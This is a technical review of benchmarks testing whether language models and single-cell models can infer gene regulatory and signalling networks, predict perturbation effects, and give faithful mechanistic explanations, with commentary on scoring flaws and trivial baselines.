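Part of the shortfall comes from the label "unknown". In TRRUST it means that the effect is unspecified or depends on the context, so a model is marked wrong if it answers "activation" based on a later paper that established the effect. When Noel and colleagues excluded pairs that had only this label, balanced accuracy approached 70% in some cases for pairs that act in one direction. Random guessing between activation and repression would score 50% on these pairs. The better models of 2024 could evidently distinguish activation from repression to some extent, but they still misclassified many effects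 that the literature describes.

Most models did better when asked to explain before answering. Claude's accuracy on genes that regulate themselves rose by 32.6%, though the database has only 24 such genes. On a different task, written reasoning didn't improve Gemma's results and sometimes made them worse. Writing an explanation may help a model recall a relationship described in papers, but it can't supply one that is missing from the literature.

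The team tried to rule out recall by testing 5,148 more pairs whose evidence came from experiments, mostly on where transcription factors bind to DNA. This test is hard to interpret. All the pairs were confirmed interactions, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. All the pairs had also appeared in the literature. And a protein can bind near a gene without changing its activity.

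Newsham and colleagues did not test the sign of an effect, meaning whether one gene activates or represses another. Their answer key counted any significant change, so a model that answered that ATR represses CD47 could score as well as one that answered that ATR activates it. A drug developer would take opposite actions based on those two answers. The sign is also easy to get wrong when reading perturbation data, because silencing a gene reverses it. If B falls when A is silenced, A activates B.

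Models that learn from measurements of gene activity instead of text also have trouble here. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared the links inside such models with the K562 screen. Over 282,250 gene pairs, the sign was right 56.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and the correlation between predicted and measured size was 0.04.

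### From a list of genes to a working simulation

Current models have been given a harder test, writing whole networks. A signalling network is a causal graph of how a message travels through a cell, for example from a hormone at the surface to the genes that respond. Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, started from three networks that experts had built by hand from the literature. The networks cover hypertrophy (the enlargement of heart muscle cells), the activation of fibroblasts (the cells that make connective tissue), and mechanosignalling (the response of heart muscle cells to stretch).

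They tested GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model received the list of molecules in a network and, for 20 of them at a time, had to name direct interactions with others on the list. An interaction consisted of a source, a target, and either stimulation or inhibition. With ten runs for each combination of model and network, this produced 90 networks. The researchers then turned each one into a simulation:

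1. They kept the interactions that also appeared in the expert network and discarded the rest.
2. A program called Netflux converted these into differential equations, in which the activity of each molecule depends on the molecules that stimulate or inhibit it. Logical rules cover cases where two inputs must act together. The method needs no measured reaction rates, and the other settings came from the expert networks.
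3. They applied a perturbation, such as adding a hormone, and let the simulation run.
4. They compared the simulated response with the result of a published experiment that the experts had not used to build the network.

There were 114 such experiments for hypertrophy, 83 for fibroblasts and 171 for mechanosignalling. In a typical one, heart muscle cells receive angiotensin II, a hormone that raises blood pressure, or isoproterenol, a drug that acts like adrenaline. The cells grow, increase their expression of genes such as ANP and BNP, and reduce their expression of SERCA. The expert network predicted this pattern correctly, but the networks written by language models reproduced only parts of it. The best match among them was the response of ANP to isoproterenol in GPT's network.

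An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models* (Tewari, Dahl and Saucerman, 2025), used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. The table compares the two versions. Each range runs from the worst to the best result among the three language models.

| | Hypertrophy | Fibroblasts | Mechanosignalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links recovered, 2025 | 27–58% | 26–50% | 24–48% |
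| Links recovered, 2026 | 38–64% | 24–60% | 29–65% |
| Experiments predicted, 2025 | 6–26% | 17–22% | 6% |
| Experiments predicted, 2026 | 6–33% | 17–22% | 6–15% |
| Experiments predicted by the expert network | 95% | 82% | 77% |

The best recovery of links rose by 6 to 16 percentage points between the two versions. Some of this gain may come from better extraction of the models' answers. In 2025 the team used search patterns to extract interactions from free text, which can miss answers in an unexpected format, and in 2026 it required a fixed format. In the earlier test, Claude recovered the most links in the hypertrophy network, and Gemini trailed the other two models on all three networks.

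The best hypertrophy result of 2026 is only 38 correct predictions out of 114. If the experiments mostly found a rise or a fall, guessing at random between the two would do better. The researchers had discarded every link that was not in the expert network, so the simulation ran on an expert network with some links missing and no false ones. When a missing link is on the only route between the hormone and a gene, the simulated gene doesn't respond at all, so the low score doesn't mean that the models had the biology backwards.

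Gaps of this kind compound along a pathway. If a signal has to cross four links and a model recovers each one independently with probability 0.6, it recovers the whole route with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%. At a recovery rate of 0.4, that falls below 3%. The calculation is only a guide, because real networks have parallel routes, which help, and the gaps tend to cluster. But it shows how a model can recover more than half of the links and still predict few of the responses.

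All three models were good at the first steps of signalling, such as the growth factor EGF acting on its receptor, and at pathways that many cell types share, such as the one from PI3K through Akt to mTOR. They did worse on the later steps, where the signal reaches particular transcription factors and genes. In fibroblasts they were unreliable on the genes that build and break down the tissue around the cell, and in mechanosignalling they missed many of the proteins that sense stretch. Textbooks cover the shared pathways thoroughly, while the later steps depend on the cell type. One would expect this pattern if the models drew mainly on what many papers repeat.

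Because the discarded links could have been true, Tewari and colleagues reran the simulations with every link the language models had proposed. The hypertrophy and mechanosignalling results improved only marginally, and in some cases got worse, but the fibroblast predictions improved substantially. Claude and GPT had written larger networks than the experts, and the researchers suggest that the extra connections may have helped with the fibroblast predictions. A denser network gives a signal more routes to its target, including wrong ones that happen to produce the right answer.

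### The chemistry of *E. coli*

In 2026 the team added a different kind of network, the core metabolism of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Its links are chemical reactions, and the models had to state what each reaction consumes and produces, in what proportions, and whether it can run backwards. A reaction counted as recovered only if all its substances and proportions matched the reference. Of the 66 reactions that specific genes control, the models recovered between 42 and 60, or 64–91%. They did far better than on the signalling networks, probably because the metabolism of *E. coli* has one of the longest literatures in biology.

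In the functional test, the researchers predicted whether the bacterium could grow on each of 14 foods, such as glucose, acetate or ethanol. They kept the recovered reactions and added those that no specific gene controls. They then used flux balance analysis, which looks for reaction rates v that satisfy S·v = 0. The matrix S records how much of each substance each reaction makes or uses up, so the equation requires that nothing inside the cell piles up or runs out. Every rate has an upper and a lower limit, and a reaction that can't run backwards has a lower limit of zero. A program then finds the permitted rates that make the most new cell material. If that maximum is practically zero, the method predicts that the bacterium does not grow. The researchers compared these predictions with recorded growth experiments.

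Most of the generated networks failed, either because they had no feasible solution or because they predicted no growth on any food. A few from Gemini and Claude came close to the reference network, so success varied between runs of the same model. GPT missed phosphoglycerate kinase and phosphoglycerate mutase, two consecutive steps in the breakdown of glucose, as well as the reaction that makes lactate. Gemini and Claude included that pathway but did poorly on the transport of malate and fumarate into the cell. The recovery score did not depend on whether a model had correctly stated that a reaction can run backwards, but the growth test did. A network could therefore get credit for a reaction and still fail the growth test because the reaction could not run in the direction the cell needed.

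### The reviewers' objections

eLife publishes its reviews, so both the criticism and the replies are open to inspection. In their first assessment of *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models*, the journal's editors described the findings as valuable and the support as solid, but limited in scope. After the revision they raised these verdicts to important and convincing. The reviewing editor made the second assessment without going back to the original reviewers.

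One reviewer objected that three networks were too few and pointed to large databases of pathways. Tewari and colleagues replied that these databases list reactions, not experimentally tested predictions, which is a fair distinction. The researchers added *E. coli* because a validated model of it exists.

The same reviewer noticed that the language models had been given only the relevant molecules. A scientist with a new problem doesn't know which genes matter, and a more realistic test would mix irrelevant ones into the list. The researchers answered that nobody can be sure a gene has no role in a network, and left the lists as they were. That is true, but they could have added genes that heart muscle cells do not express. The reported scores therefore come from an easier task than the one a biologist usually has.

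The first version also counted only the true links that a model found, so a model could have raised its score by proposing more links. The revision added precision, the share of proposed links that are in the expert network. Gemini was substantially more precise than Claude or GPT, but all three scored similarly on a measure that combines precision with recovery. Plain accuracy would not have shown these results, because the hypertrophy network contains only 191 of the 11,236 possible links.

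Claude and GPT proposed many of the same links beyond those in the experts' network. These could be real links that biologists have established since the experts built it, or both models could have misread the same papers. Their agreement isn't enough to tell which. The pooled answers from all thirty runs still missed 33 of the 191 links in the hypertrophy network.

The harshest objection was that equations with so many adjustable settings can be made to produce any result, which would make the simulation test meaningless. Tewari and colleagues pointed out that they had not fitted the equations to the test data. The best answer is that the expert networks predicted 77–95% of the experiments with the same kind of equations and the same settings, so the test can separate good networks from bad ones.

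A second reviewer asked for newer language models and for separate figures on direction, sign and invented molecules. The team supplied the newer models but answered the request for separate figures less completely. For sign, the researchers compared the overall share of stimulating links, in tables that they left out of the revised article. Stimulating links make up 86.4% of the hypertrophy network, compared with 91.7% in Claude's networks, 90.5% in Gemini's and 89.3% in GPT's. All three shares are slightly too high for this network, though the researchers found no consistent bias across the three systems. However, a similar overall share does not show that the individual signs are right. A model that labelled every link in this network as stimulating would get 86% of the signs right but every inhibitory link wrong.

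Reversed arrows are harder to see in these scores. If a model writes B→A where the experts have A→B, it is marked down for one missing link and one false one, the same as if it had missed the link and made up an unrelated one. The AUROC in the cancer-gene test has a similar weakness, because a model that gave both directions of every pair the same score could still do better than chance. A cleaner test would take the pairs with an effect in only one direction and count how often the model scores that direction higher. Newsham and colleagues showed this comparison only for ATR and CD47.

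The 2025 version discarded any interaction that named a protein or process outside the network, so invented molecules did not affect the predictions, and how often they appeared is unknown. The researchers also asked the models for the PubMed number of a paper supporting each link. These numbers were "rarely accurate", and the 2026 prompts did not include this request.

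## Can they predict what a perturbation will do to a cell?

Before paying for a screen, researchers want to know whether silencing one gene will change another's activity, and they seldom need a whole gene network. In the standard form of this task, a language model receives the names of a cell type, a gene to silence and a second gene. It must predict whether the second gene's activity will change and, if so, whether it will rise or fall.

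PerturbQA is the best-known test of whether language models can predict a perturbation's effects on a cell. Wu and colleagues built it from Perturb-seq screens in four human cell lines: K562, RPE1, HepG2 (liver cancer) and Jurkat (T cells). They split the data by silenced gene, so no gene silenced in a test question is silenced in the training examples. The K562 data has 1,564 silenced genes for training and 267 for testing. Pairing the 267 test genes with other genes gives 23,212 questions, and the second gene changed in 3,119 of them (13.4%).

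### One question from PerturbQA

Does silencing AARS2 in K562 cells change the activity of AAK1? AARS2 encodes an enzyme that mitochondria need to build proteins, and AAK1 helps to control how a cell takes in material through its membrane. Wu and colleagues put the question to a language model with a method they call SUMMER, which has three steps:

1. **Summarize.** Llama 3 70B condenses database entries into two short descriptions of each gene. One covers what silencing the gene might do, and the other covers what might affect the gene.
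2. **Retrieve.** A program looks up genes that share many database links with AARS2 or AAK1 and collects up to 15 measured results from the training data. For this question it found 12. In one of them, silencing NARS2, which encodes a similar mitochondrial enzyme, did not change a gene called REPS1.
3. **Answer.** The smaller Llama 3 8B reads all this, works through questions about which genes resemble each other and what affected them, and answers yes, no or "insufficient evidence".

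The model answered no, reasoning that silencing similar genes had changed nothing in the examples. It wrote that silencing AARS2 does not affect SPHK1 or PTCD1, but the examples for those two genes had silenced MTIF2 and CLPX. It also listed AAK1 among the genes that AARS2 does not affect, even though it had been asked whether silencing AARS2 affects AAK1.

"No" is a safe answer here because it is correct for 87% of the K562 questions. "Yes" would have been just as easy to justify, since faulty protein production in mitochondria can set off a stress response that changes the expression of many genes.

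### How the methods scored

Wu and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each responding gene, then averaged over genes. A model therefore scores well only by distinguishing the perturbations that affect a given gene from those that don't, and predicting that some genes respond more often than others doesn't raise its score. The ranges below cover the four cell lines.

| Method | Does the gene change? | In which direction? |
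|---|---|---|
| Say yes if the two proteins are known to bind | 0.52–0.54 | – |
| GEARS, trained on cell data and gene networks | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.64 |
| scGPT, trained on cell data | 0.48–0.52 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, direct answer | 0.51–0.52 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Average of the retrieved results, no language model | 0.55–0.58 | 0.50 |
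| SUMMER | 0.58–0.61 | 0.62–0.66 |

Llama did no better than guessing without relevant experimental results in the prompt, even when it had descriptions of both genes. Asking it to reason step by step made no difference. SUMMER did better, but much of its advantage in predicting whether a gene changes came from the retrieved results. Averaging those results scored 0.58 in RPE1 cells, the same as SUMMER. The language model contributed more to predicting the direction of change, where the average was useless.

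Wu and colleagues read 300 of SUMMER's answers and found that reversed causation was a common error. For example, the model would predict that silencing a gene changes other genes that are merely related to that gene's upstream regulator. Other answers relied on statements too general to determine the effect, such as that mitochondrial function may affect a gene.

The third task, explaining why a group of genes behaves alike, went better. A molecular biologist judged SUMMER's summary more informative than a standard statistical analysis for 21 of 25 groups. The summary matched the biology in the experts' original label for 18. Most of the misses were vague. For example, the model called one group "Regulators of Cellular Homeostasis and Signaling", while the experts had labelled it "NFkB signaling", after a specific immune pathway.

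This is a much easier task, because the model describes a result that already exists.

### Newer models

Llama 3 8B was a small model in 2024. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with SUMMER-style prompts, including Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026. Qwen3.5-9B's per-gene AUROC was 0.485 in K562 cells and about 0.47 in the other three lines. These scores are below 0.5 because the researchers multiplied them by the share of questions the model answered. Without that adjustment, they are 0.51 to 0.52, which is still close to guessing.

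Surprisingly, a newer model scored lower than SUMMER's original AUROC of 0.60. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues averaged three runs for each question, while Yuan and colleagues used one. Averaging several yes-or-no answers gives a finer ranking, which tends to raise the AUROC.

They also tested GPT-5.4 mini, but only on drugs, using data from the C32 melanoma cell line. When prompted to simulate the cell step by step, it scored 0.492 per gene, or about 0.55 without the adjustment. These are all small models, so the largest models of 2026 may do better.

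Yuan and colleagues also conclude that language models systematically predict too many effects, but their figures show this only for the older models. In the drug data, 29.0% of the tested pairs had a real effect. Mistral 7B answered yes in 92.1% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 80.2%, compared with 26.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 17.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. The newer models' rates were much closer to the real one, but these models could still hardly tell which drugs would affect a given gene.

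Models also have difficulty predicting whether a drug will raise or lower a gene's expression. *Progressive Multi-Agent Reasoning for Biological Perturbation Prediction* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on genes that were already known to respond and that moved in the same direction in at least 70% of the experimental conditions. Across eight tissues, four general-purpose models with 8 to 30 billion parameters had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.66, and most were near 0.5.

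In one of their examples, a model can know the biology and still confuse a rise with a fall. The protein ERK switches on the gene DUSP6, which encodes a protein that inhibits ERK. A drug that blocks the pathway upstream of ERK should therefore lower DUSP6. Models often predict a rise because they confuse DUSP6's effect on ERK with ERK's effect on DUSP6.

Additional training appears to help considerably. *SynthPert* (2025) describes a language model trained on synthetic reasoning traces. It scored 0.78 in RPE1 cells and 0.79 in Jurkat cells at predicting whether a gene changes, compared with 0.58 in both for SUMMER. This training makes it a biological reasoning model, like rbio1. A later section discusses how such training works.

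### SC-Arena

Yes-or-no questions are easy to grade, but biologists often ask open ones. *SC-Arena* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a "cell sentence", a text version of a cell's gene activity. For 138 genetic perturbations, the model has to name the genes whose activity will rise or fall and write the resulting cell sentence. The four other tasks are naming a cell's type, describing the cell in prose, writing a cell sentence for a given cell type, and answering questions based on research papers.

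Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers convert the grades to a scale of 0 to 100. They give the grader the reference answer and relevant entries from biological databases. For perturbations, these entries describe what the genes do. For cell types, they come from the Cell Ontology hierarchy, so naming a close relative of the right type can earn partial credit. Grades on the cell-type task had a rank correlation of 0.62 with how close the answer was to the right type in the hierarchy, so they reflected the biology at least roughly.

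| Task | Ten general-purpose models | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer research questions | 64.1–74.5 | 64.1 |
| Describe a cell | 51.1–67.9 | 67.9 |
| Write a cell sentence | 15.5–63.0 | 18.6–43.9 |
| Name the cell type | 12.6–40.8 | 34.1–47.3 |
| Predict a perturbation | 28.8–37.5 | 21.6–26.0 |

The general-purpose models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2, so the results apply to models from 2024 and 2025. Zhao and colleagues call these models "fluent but not faithful" because they describe cells well but predict their responses badly. Larger models were hardly better at predicting the effects of perturbations. Qwen2.5-14B scored 34.8 and Qwen3-235B scored 35.9, although the larger model was 11.6 points better at naming cell types.

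The grades of 68 for a description and 37 for a list of genes are hard to compare, because a description can be vague and still correct, while a list must name specific genes. The main results also include no trivial baseline. The models learned almost nothing about individual perturbations if naming the same twenty stress genes every time would earn 35 points, but a good deal if it would earn only 5.

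The scores are also uncertain because the grader uses gene functions, so it may give credit for genes that could plausibly have responded but did not. The poor perturbation scores agree with the results from PerturbQA, which are better evidence because PerturbQA checks each answer against a measurement.

### Why trivial baselines matter

Some genes respond to almost every perturbation. Suppose gene S responds to 60 of 100 perturbations and gene Q to 2 of 100. A program that ignores which gene was silenced can give every question about S a score of 0.60 and every question about Q a score of 0.02. Its AUROC is 0.84 over all 200 questions but 0.5 within either gene, because it gives every perturbation the same score for a given gene.

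Yuan and colleagues ran this baseline on PerturbQA. It scored 0.954 over all questions and 0.500 per gene in K562 cells. The next table compares it with Qwen3.5-9B and with two recent models trained on cell data, STATE and PerturbDiff.

| K562 cells | All questions together | Per gene |
|---|---|---|
| How often the gene responded in training | 0.954 | 0.500 |
| PerturbDiff | 0.888 | 0.495 |
| STATE | 0.629 | 0.504 |
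| Qwen3.5-9B with SUMMER-style prompts | 0.511 | 0.485 |

The first row, a simple count of how often each gene responds, scores better than PerturbDiff's otherwise impressive 0.888. This is evidence that PerturbDiff mostly learned which genes respond often, and learned that less accurately than the count captures it.

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025). It used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells. Seven deep-learning models, five of them pretrained on data from large collections of cells, learned from the results for the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs.

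One baseline predicted no change at all. Another added the two genes' separate effects, so if one gene raises B by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and the other by 0.5, it predicts 1.5 for the pair. All seven models had larger errors than this additive baseline. The main reason to want a complex model is to identify pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum, and none of the seven did this better than the no-change baseline.

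Miller and colleagues disagreed in an October 2025 preprint, *Deep learning-based genetic perturbation models do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics*. They objected to the scoring, which does have a problem. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) points out that most genes barely change after a perturbation. Every model it tested could therefore approximate the cell's overall profile, and a small average error is little evidence that a model is right about the few genes that matter.

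Correlation can mislead too, because many perturbations share a generic response. Suppose that silencing any gene changes four stress genes by +2, +2, −2 and −2, and silencing gene A adds a specific effect of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The measured changes are then 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5. A model that always predicts the shared response has a correlation of 0.97 with these numbers, even though its prediction includes nothing specific to A. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) therefore subtracts the average response to the training perturbations before computing the correlation. After that subtraction, this model's prediction would be zero for every gene.

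Which model ranks highest can depend on the measure. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports 14 measures on human blood cells and includes a baseline that predicts an average. The baseline beat CPA, an older neural network, on all 14. It tied with PerturbDiff at 0.564 on the overlap between predicted and real lists of changed genes, and beat STATE, which scored 0.512. But PerturbDiff scored higher than the baseline, 0.972 to 0.730, on one measure of whether a prediction resembles its own perturbation more than the others.

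So some cell models do learn more than an average, at least in some datasets, as the rebuttal claims. The rebuttal is weaker against the result on gene pairs, because the additive baseline is informative in that it uses the measured effect of each gene. On PerturbQA's K562 questions, STATE and PerturbDiff still did no better than chance on the per-gene score, which removes the advantage of knowing which genes respond often.

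### What limits performance

Rare effects are a bigger problem for users than for test scores, because the rarer effects are, the more of a model's predicted effects are false. Wu and colleagues kept at most the 20 strongest changes for each perturbation and sampled 100 genes that did not change, so the 13.4% rate of effects in their K562 questions partly reflects how they selected genes. Suppose a model finds 60% of real effects and wrongly flags 20% of non-effects. On these questions, 32% of the effects it predicts would be real. On the cancer genes in the previous section, where only 2% of pairs showed an effect, 6% of its predicted effects would be real.

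Measurement noise is a smaller part of the explanation than one might expect, because PerturbQA leaves out borderline cases. A K562 pair counts as an effect only if it was significant in two separate screens, and in the other cell lines the researchers dropped pairs with p-values between 0.01 and 0.1. These exclusions make the test easier than real use, where borderline cases remain.

The labels are also predictable to some extent. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that finds perturbations related to the one in question and checks how the same gene responded to them. It uses no language model, and its per-gene AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.73 in the four cell lines, so noise cannot be the reason that language models score 0.5.

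Differences between cell types are a more serious obstacle. In the K562 test data, 81% of the genes that changed went up, compared with 40% in RPE1 and 33% in Jurkat. The screens covered different genes, which may explain part of this difference, but a rule of thumb about direction learned in one cell line could mislead in another.

There are good biological reasons for such differences. RPE1 cells have working p53 and K562 cells do not, so silencing a gene whose loss damages DNA can switch on CDKN1A through p53 only in RPE1 cells. A capable model could recall this, but SUMMER's prompt doesn't mention it and describes K562 cells only as immortalized leukaemia cells of a certain type. Models trained on cell data have trouble here as well. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026), which draws on screens of K562 and RPE1 cells, reports that success at predicting CRISPRi effects failed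 to transfer.

Finally, the literature covers few of these effects. In the K562 test questions, the two proteins were known to bind in 9.4% of pairs with an effect and 3.2% of pairs without one. Pairs known to bind were more than twice as likely as the average pair to show an effect (31% compared with 13.4%), but about nine in ten effects occurred in pairs not known to bind. Looser links, such as belonging to the same pathway, did not help predict an effect, because they were about as common in pairs without one (22.2%) as in pairs with one (21.4%).

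A model can still use general knowledge of biology to choose which measurements to rely on. In one experiment in *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs*, a simple method looked up related genes in a database and used their measured effects to predict those of an untested perturbation. The predictions improved when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no extra training for the task, edited the list of genes, though the differences between methods were small.

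## Does the stated mechanism explain the answer?

When a language model predicts the effect of a perturbation, it usually gives a mechanism too. A biologist might use the mechanism to choose the next gene to silence, in which case it has to be true, meaning that the cell works that way. A biologist might also use it to judge whether the prediction is worth testing. The mechanism then has to be faithful as well, meaning that it describes what led the model to its answer. Otherwise, checking the mechanism reveals little about the answer.

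A mechanism can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose someone asks two models what silencing the gene MDM2 will do to CDKN1A in RPE1 cells. The MDM2 protein marks p53 for destruction, and p53 switches on CDKN1A, so CDKN1A should rise. The first model gives this mechanism and predicts a rise. Its mechanism is true but not faithful, because the model would have predicted a rise for any silenced gene, having been trained on text in which CDKN1A rises in many experiments. The second model gives a faithful but false mechanism. It has wrongly learned that MDM2 protects p53, and it uses this to predict that silencing MDM2 will lower p53 and therefore CDKN1A.

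To test whether a stated mechanism is faithful to how the model reached its answer, we can change something in the question that the mechanism depends on and check whether the answer changes. For example, silencing p53 itself should lower CDKN1A expression, so asking about that case would expose a model that always predicts a rise. Whether the mechanism is true is a separate question, which experiments on cells can settle.

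### An answer key for mechanisms

Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PertReason*, built a test called PertReasonQA that grades the mechanism as well as the answer, whereas most of PerturbQA grades only the answer. Each question names a cell type, a perturbation (a drug or a genetic change) and a second gene, and asks whether that gene's activity goes up, goes down or stays unchanged. The data cover six cell lines and four types of immune cell. To get a reference mechanism for each question, the researchers took four steps:

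1. They started from a knowledge graph, a database of published links between genes, called OmniPath. Where it did not specify whether a link activates or inhibits, they went by the majority of statements in INDRA CoGEx, a collection of findings from papers.
2. They weighted each link by the resting expression of its two genes, which is their activity in that type of cell before the perturbation.
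3. A program searched for up to four highly weighted paths from the perturbation to the second gene, each with at most four links.
4. They kept only the paths whose signs agreed with the measured change.

The weight of a link is the product of two factors, one for each gene. The source gene's factor is 1/(1 + e^(−10(b − τ))), with a minimum of 0.05, where b is the gene's resting expression and τ is a threshold for that cell type. The target gene's factor follows the same curve, rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1, because a gene that is silent at rest may still switch on after a perturbation. The weight is 0.93 if both genes are 0.3 units above the threshold and 0.026 if both are 0.3 units below it, in which case the program will normally search for another route.

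The sign check multiplies the signs of the links in a path and compares the product with the observed change in the gene. In one path from the drug IN1451 to the gene LZIC, the drug inhibits MAPK1 (−1), MAPK1 activates HIF1A (+1), and HIF1A activates LZIC (+1). The product is −1, which means a fall. LZIC did fall in myeloid cells, a group of immune cells, so this path passes. If HIF1A repressed LZIC instead, the product would be +1 and the path would fail. Some links still have no known sign after the first step. Kim and colleagues let such a link count as either sign, up to a limit, so a path that contains one can agree with both a rise and a fall.

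For genes that did not change, the researchers used a different rule. They kept a path only if the gene had no room to respond, because it was already nearly silent when an inhibiting signal reached it or already at its maximum when an activating signal did. In natural killer cells, for instance, LZIC has low resting expression, and the drug did not change it. The rule leaves out a simpler explanation, that the perturbation never affected the gene.

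The rule also makes the answers partly predictable from the wording of the prompt. The prompt describes each gene's resting expression as low, medium or high, and under this rule a medium gene can never be one of the unchanged cases. A model trained on such questions could learn this pattern without learning any biology.

### Right answers and right reasons

A model taking the test has to list its mechanism as a series of links. Kim and colleagues count the mechanism as correct if the links form a connected path from the perturbation to the second gene and include at least half of the reference links (an edge recall of at least 0.5).

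This rule penalizes sign errors lightly. When the researchers reversed one important sign in each of 160 reference mechanisms, edge recall fell by only 0.214 on average, so a mechanism that implies the opposite outcome can still count as a correct reason.

They compared general-purpose models with PertReasonLM, a biological reasoning model they built from the small general model Qwen3-4B. They trained PertReasonLM first on outcomes alone, then on written versions of the reference paths, and finally with a reward that depended mostly on the answer and partly on the links. The table shows how often each combination of answer and reason occurred across 29,477 test questions.

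| | Qwen3-4B | PertReasonLM |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right reason | 33.2% | 72.6% |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Wrong answer, right reason | 55.9% | 26.0% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 8.1% | 0.3% |

More than half of Qwen's answers were wrong but came with a reason that was scored as correct. This can happen because the prompt in this version of the test supplies candidate paths, which the program finds without knowing the outcome and which often overlap with the reference. A model can copy these paths and get credit for its reason, but still fail to work out what they imply.

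Removing the paths from the prompt shows what a model can supply on its own. The next table covers a smaller set of 1,991 questions, which the researchers also gave to two OpenAI models. Random guessing has a balanced accuracy of 0.333.

| | Balanced accuracy, with paths | Balanced accuracy, without | Edge recall, with paths | Edge recall, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.371 | 0.338 | 0.837 | 0.137 |
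| GPT-5.4 | 0.386 | 0.405 | 0.750 | 0.198 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.437 | 0.440 | 0.823 | 0.225 |
| PertReasonLM | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.980 | 0.396 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did better than guessing, but it found fewer than a quarter of the reference links on its own. PertReasonLM predicted far better, as expected, since it had trained on the same kind of data. Without the paths, its edge recall fell by more than half, but its accuracy barely fell. On the full test without paths, 42.4% of its responses gave a right answer with a wrong reason. Those answers probably didn't come from an ability to name the reference mechanism.

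However, training on mechanisms did help PertReasonLM predict outcomes. Its balanced accuracy was 0.613 after training on outcomes alone, 0.681 after also training on written mechanisms, and 0.704 after the reward stage. Training it on more outcome data instead did not produce the same gain. The exception was a set of questions about activating two genes at once, where the outcome-only version did slightly better.

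The clue about resting expression can't explain all of this improvement either. The researchers also tested questions for which they had found no path that fitted the outcome, so the rule about unchanged genes did not apply. On these questions, PertReasonLM had a balanced accuracy of 0.49 to 0.69 before the reward stage, compared with 0.31 to 0.39 for Qwen.

### Do the reference paths describe the cell?

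One objection to the reference paths is that the researchers chose them to fit the outcome. The experiment showed that LZIC fell after the drug, but not that the effect passed through HIF1A. A path with the right sign is easy to find. If each of four candidate paths were equally likely to have either sign, at least one would match the observed direction 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Real paths share links, which lowers that figure, and for thousands of questions no path fitted. But a fit is still weak evidence that the path is the real mechanism.

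In an audit by Kim and colleagues, a biologist checked 160 randomly chosen reference mechanisms against the literature and judged 58.1% supported, 38.8% uncertain and 3.1% unsupported. The supported share was 72.5% for drugs and 43.8% for genetic perturbations. Evidence from the right type of cell was available for only 26.9% of the 160 mechanisms. The biologist recorded support for every necessary link in 42 of them, but this count is probably too low because the exhaustive check covered only 100 mechanisms.

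The audit shows that most of the reference paths are plausible and that few contradict the literature. It can't show that a path carried the effect, because that would require blocking a gene in the middle of the path and repeating the experiment. Real effects also tend to take many routes at once, as in the 788-gene network described earlier. A "right reason" in PertReasonQA is therefore one that agrees with a plausible published route, and some of the reasons marked wrong may be true alternatives.

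An explanation can be coherent and still have little biological support. In a further check, the researchers used a fixed set of rules to score the biological support for mechanisms from several sources, with the sources hidden. PertReasonLM's mechanisms scored 0.869 out of 1, GPT-5.4's 0.769 and Qwen's 0.569. Mechanisms that the researchers had deliberately corrupted scored 0.047, despite a perfect score for coherence.

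### Changing one input at a time

Qwen's responses about IN1451 also raise doubts about faithfulness. Without paths in the prompt, the model predicted that LZIC would rise in all three types of immune cell. In its explanations, the drug inhibited MAPK1 in myeloid cells, HIF1A in T cells and MEK in natural killer cells. A drug's direct target is unlikely to change this way between cell types. The pattern would make sense if the model had arrived at "up" first and then generated a mechanism to fit, but three responses are too few to establish this.

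Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, tested six biological reasoning models by changing one input at a time. One of the models, BioReason, predicts which of 37 diseases a DNA variant contributes to. Evo 2, a genome model, converts the normal and altered DNA into numbers for BioReason, which also receives a text that names the gene and describes its pathway. If BioReason reasons from the DNA, shuffling the DNA letters should make its predictions much less accurate.

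BioReason's accuracy was 84.7% with both the real and the shuffled DNA. Shuffling changed 7% of its answers, but 35 went from right to wrong and 36 from wrong to right.

Shuffled DNA is unlike any natural DNA, so a model might react to it oddly. The researchers also ran conflict tests, in which all the inputs are real but come from two different cases. They gave BioReason the DNA from case A and the text from case B, using only cases that it had answered correctly when tested on each separately. If the model relied on the DNA, it would name A's disease, but it named B's disease in 97.9% of these tests.

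The table gives the results for all six models. The scores use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Model and task | Effect of shuffling the biological data | What the model followed in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| BioReason, disease from DNA | 0.847 → 0.847 | Text, 97.9% |
| BioReason-Pro, protein function | 0.855 → 0.856 | Text, 99.7% |
| ChatNT, splice donor sites in DNA | 0.988 → 0.502 | Not tested |
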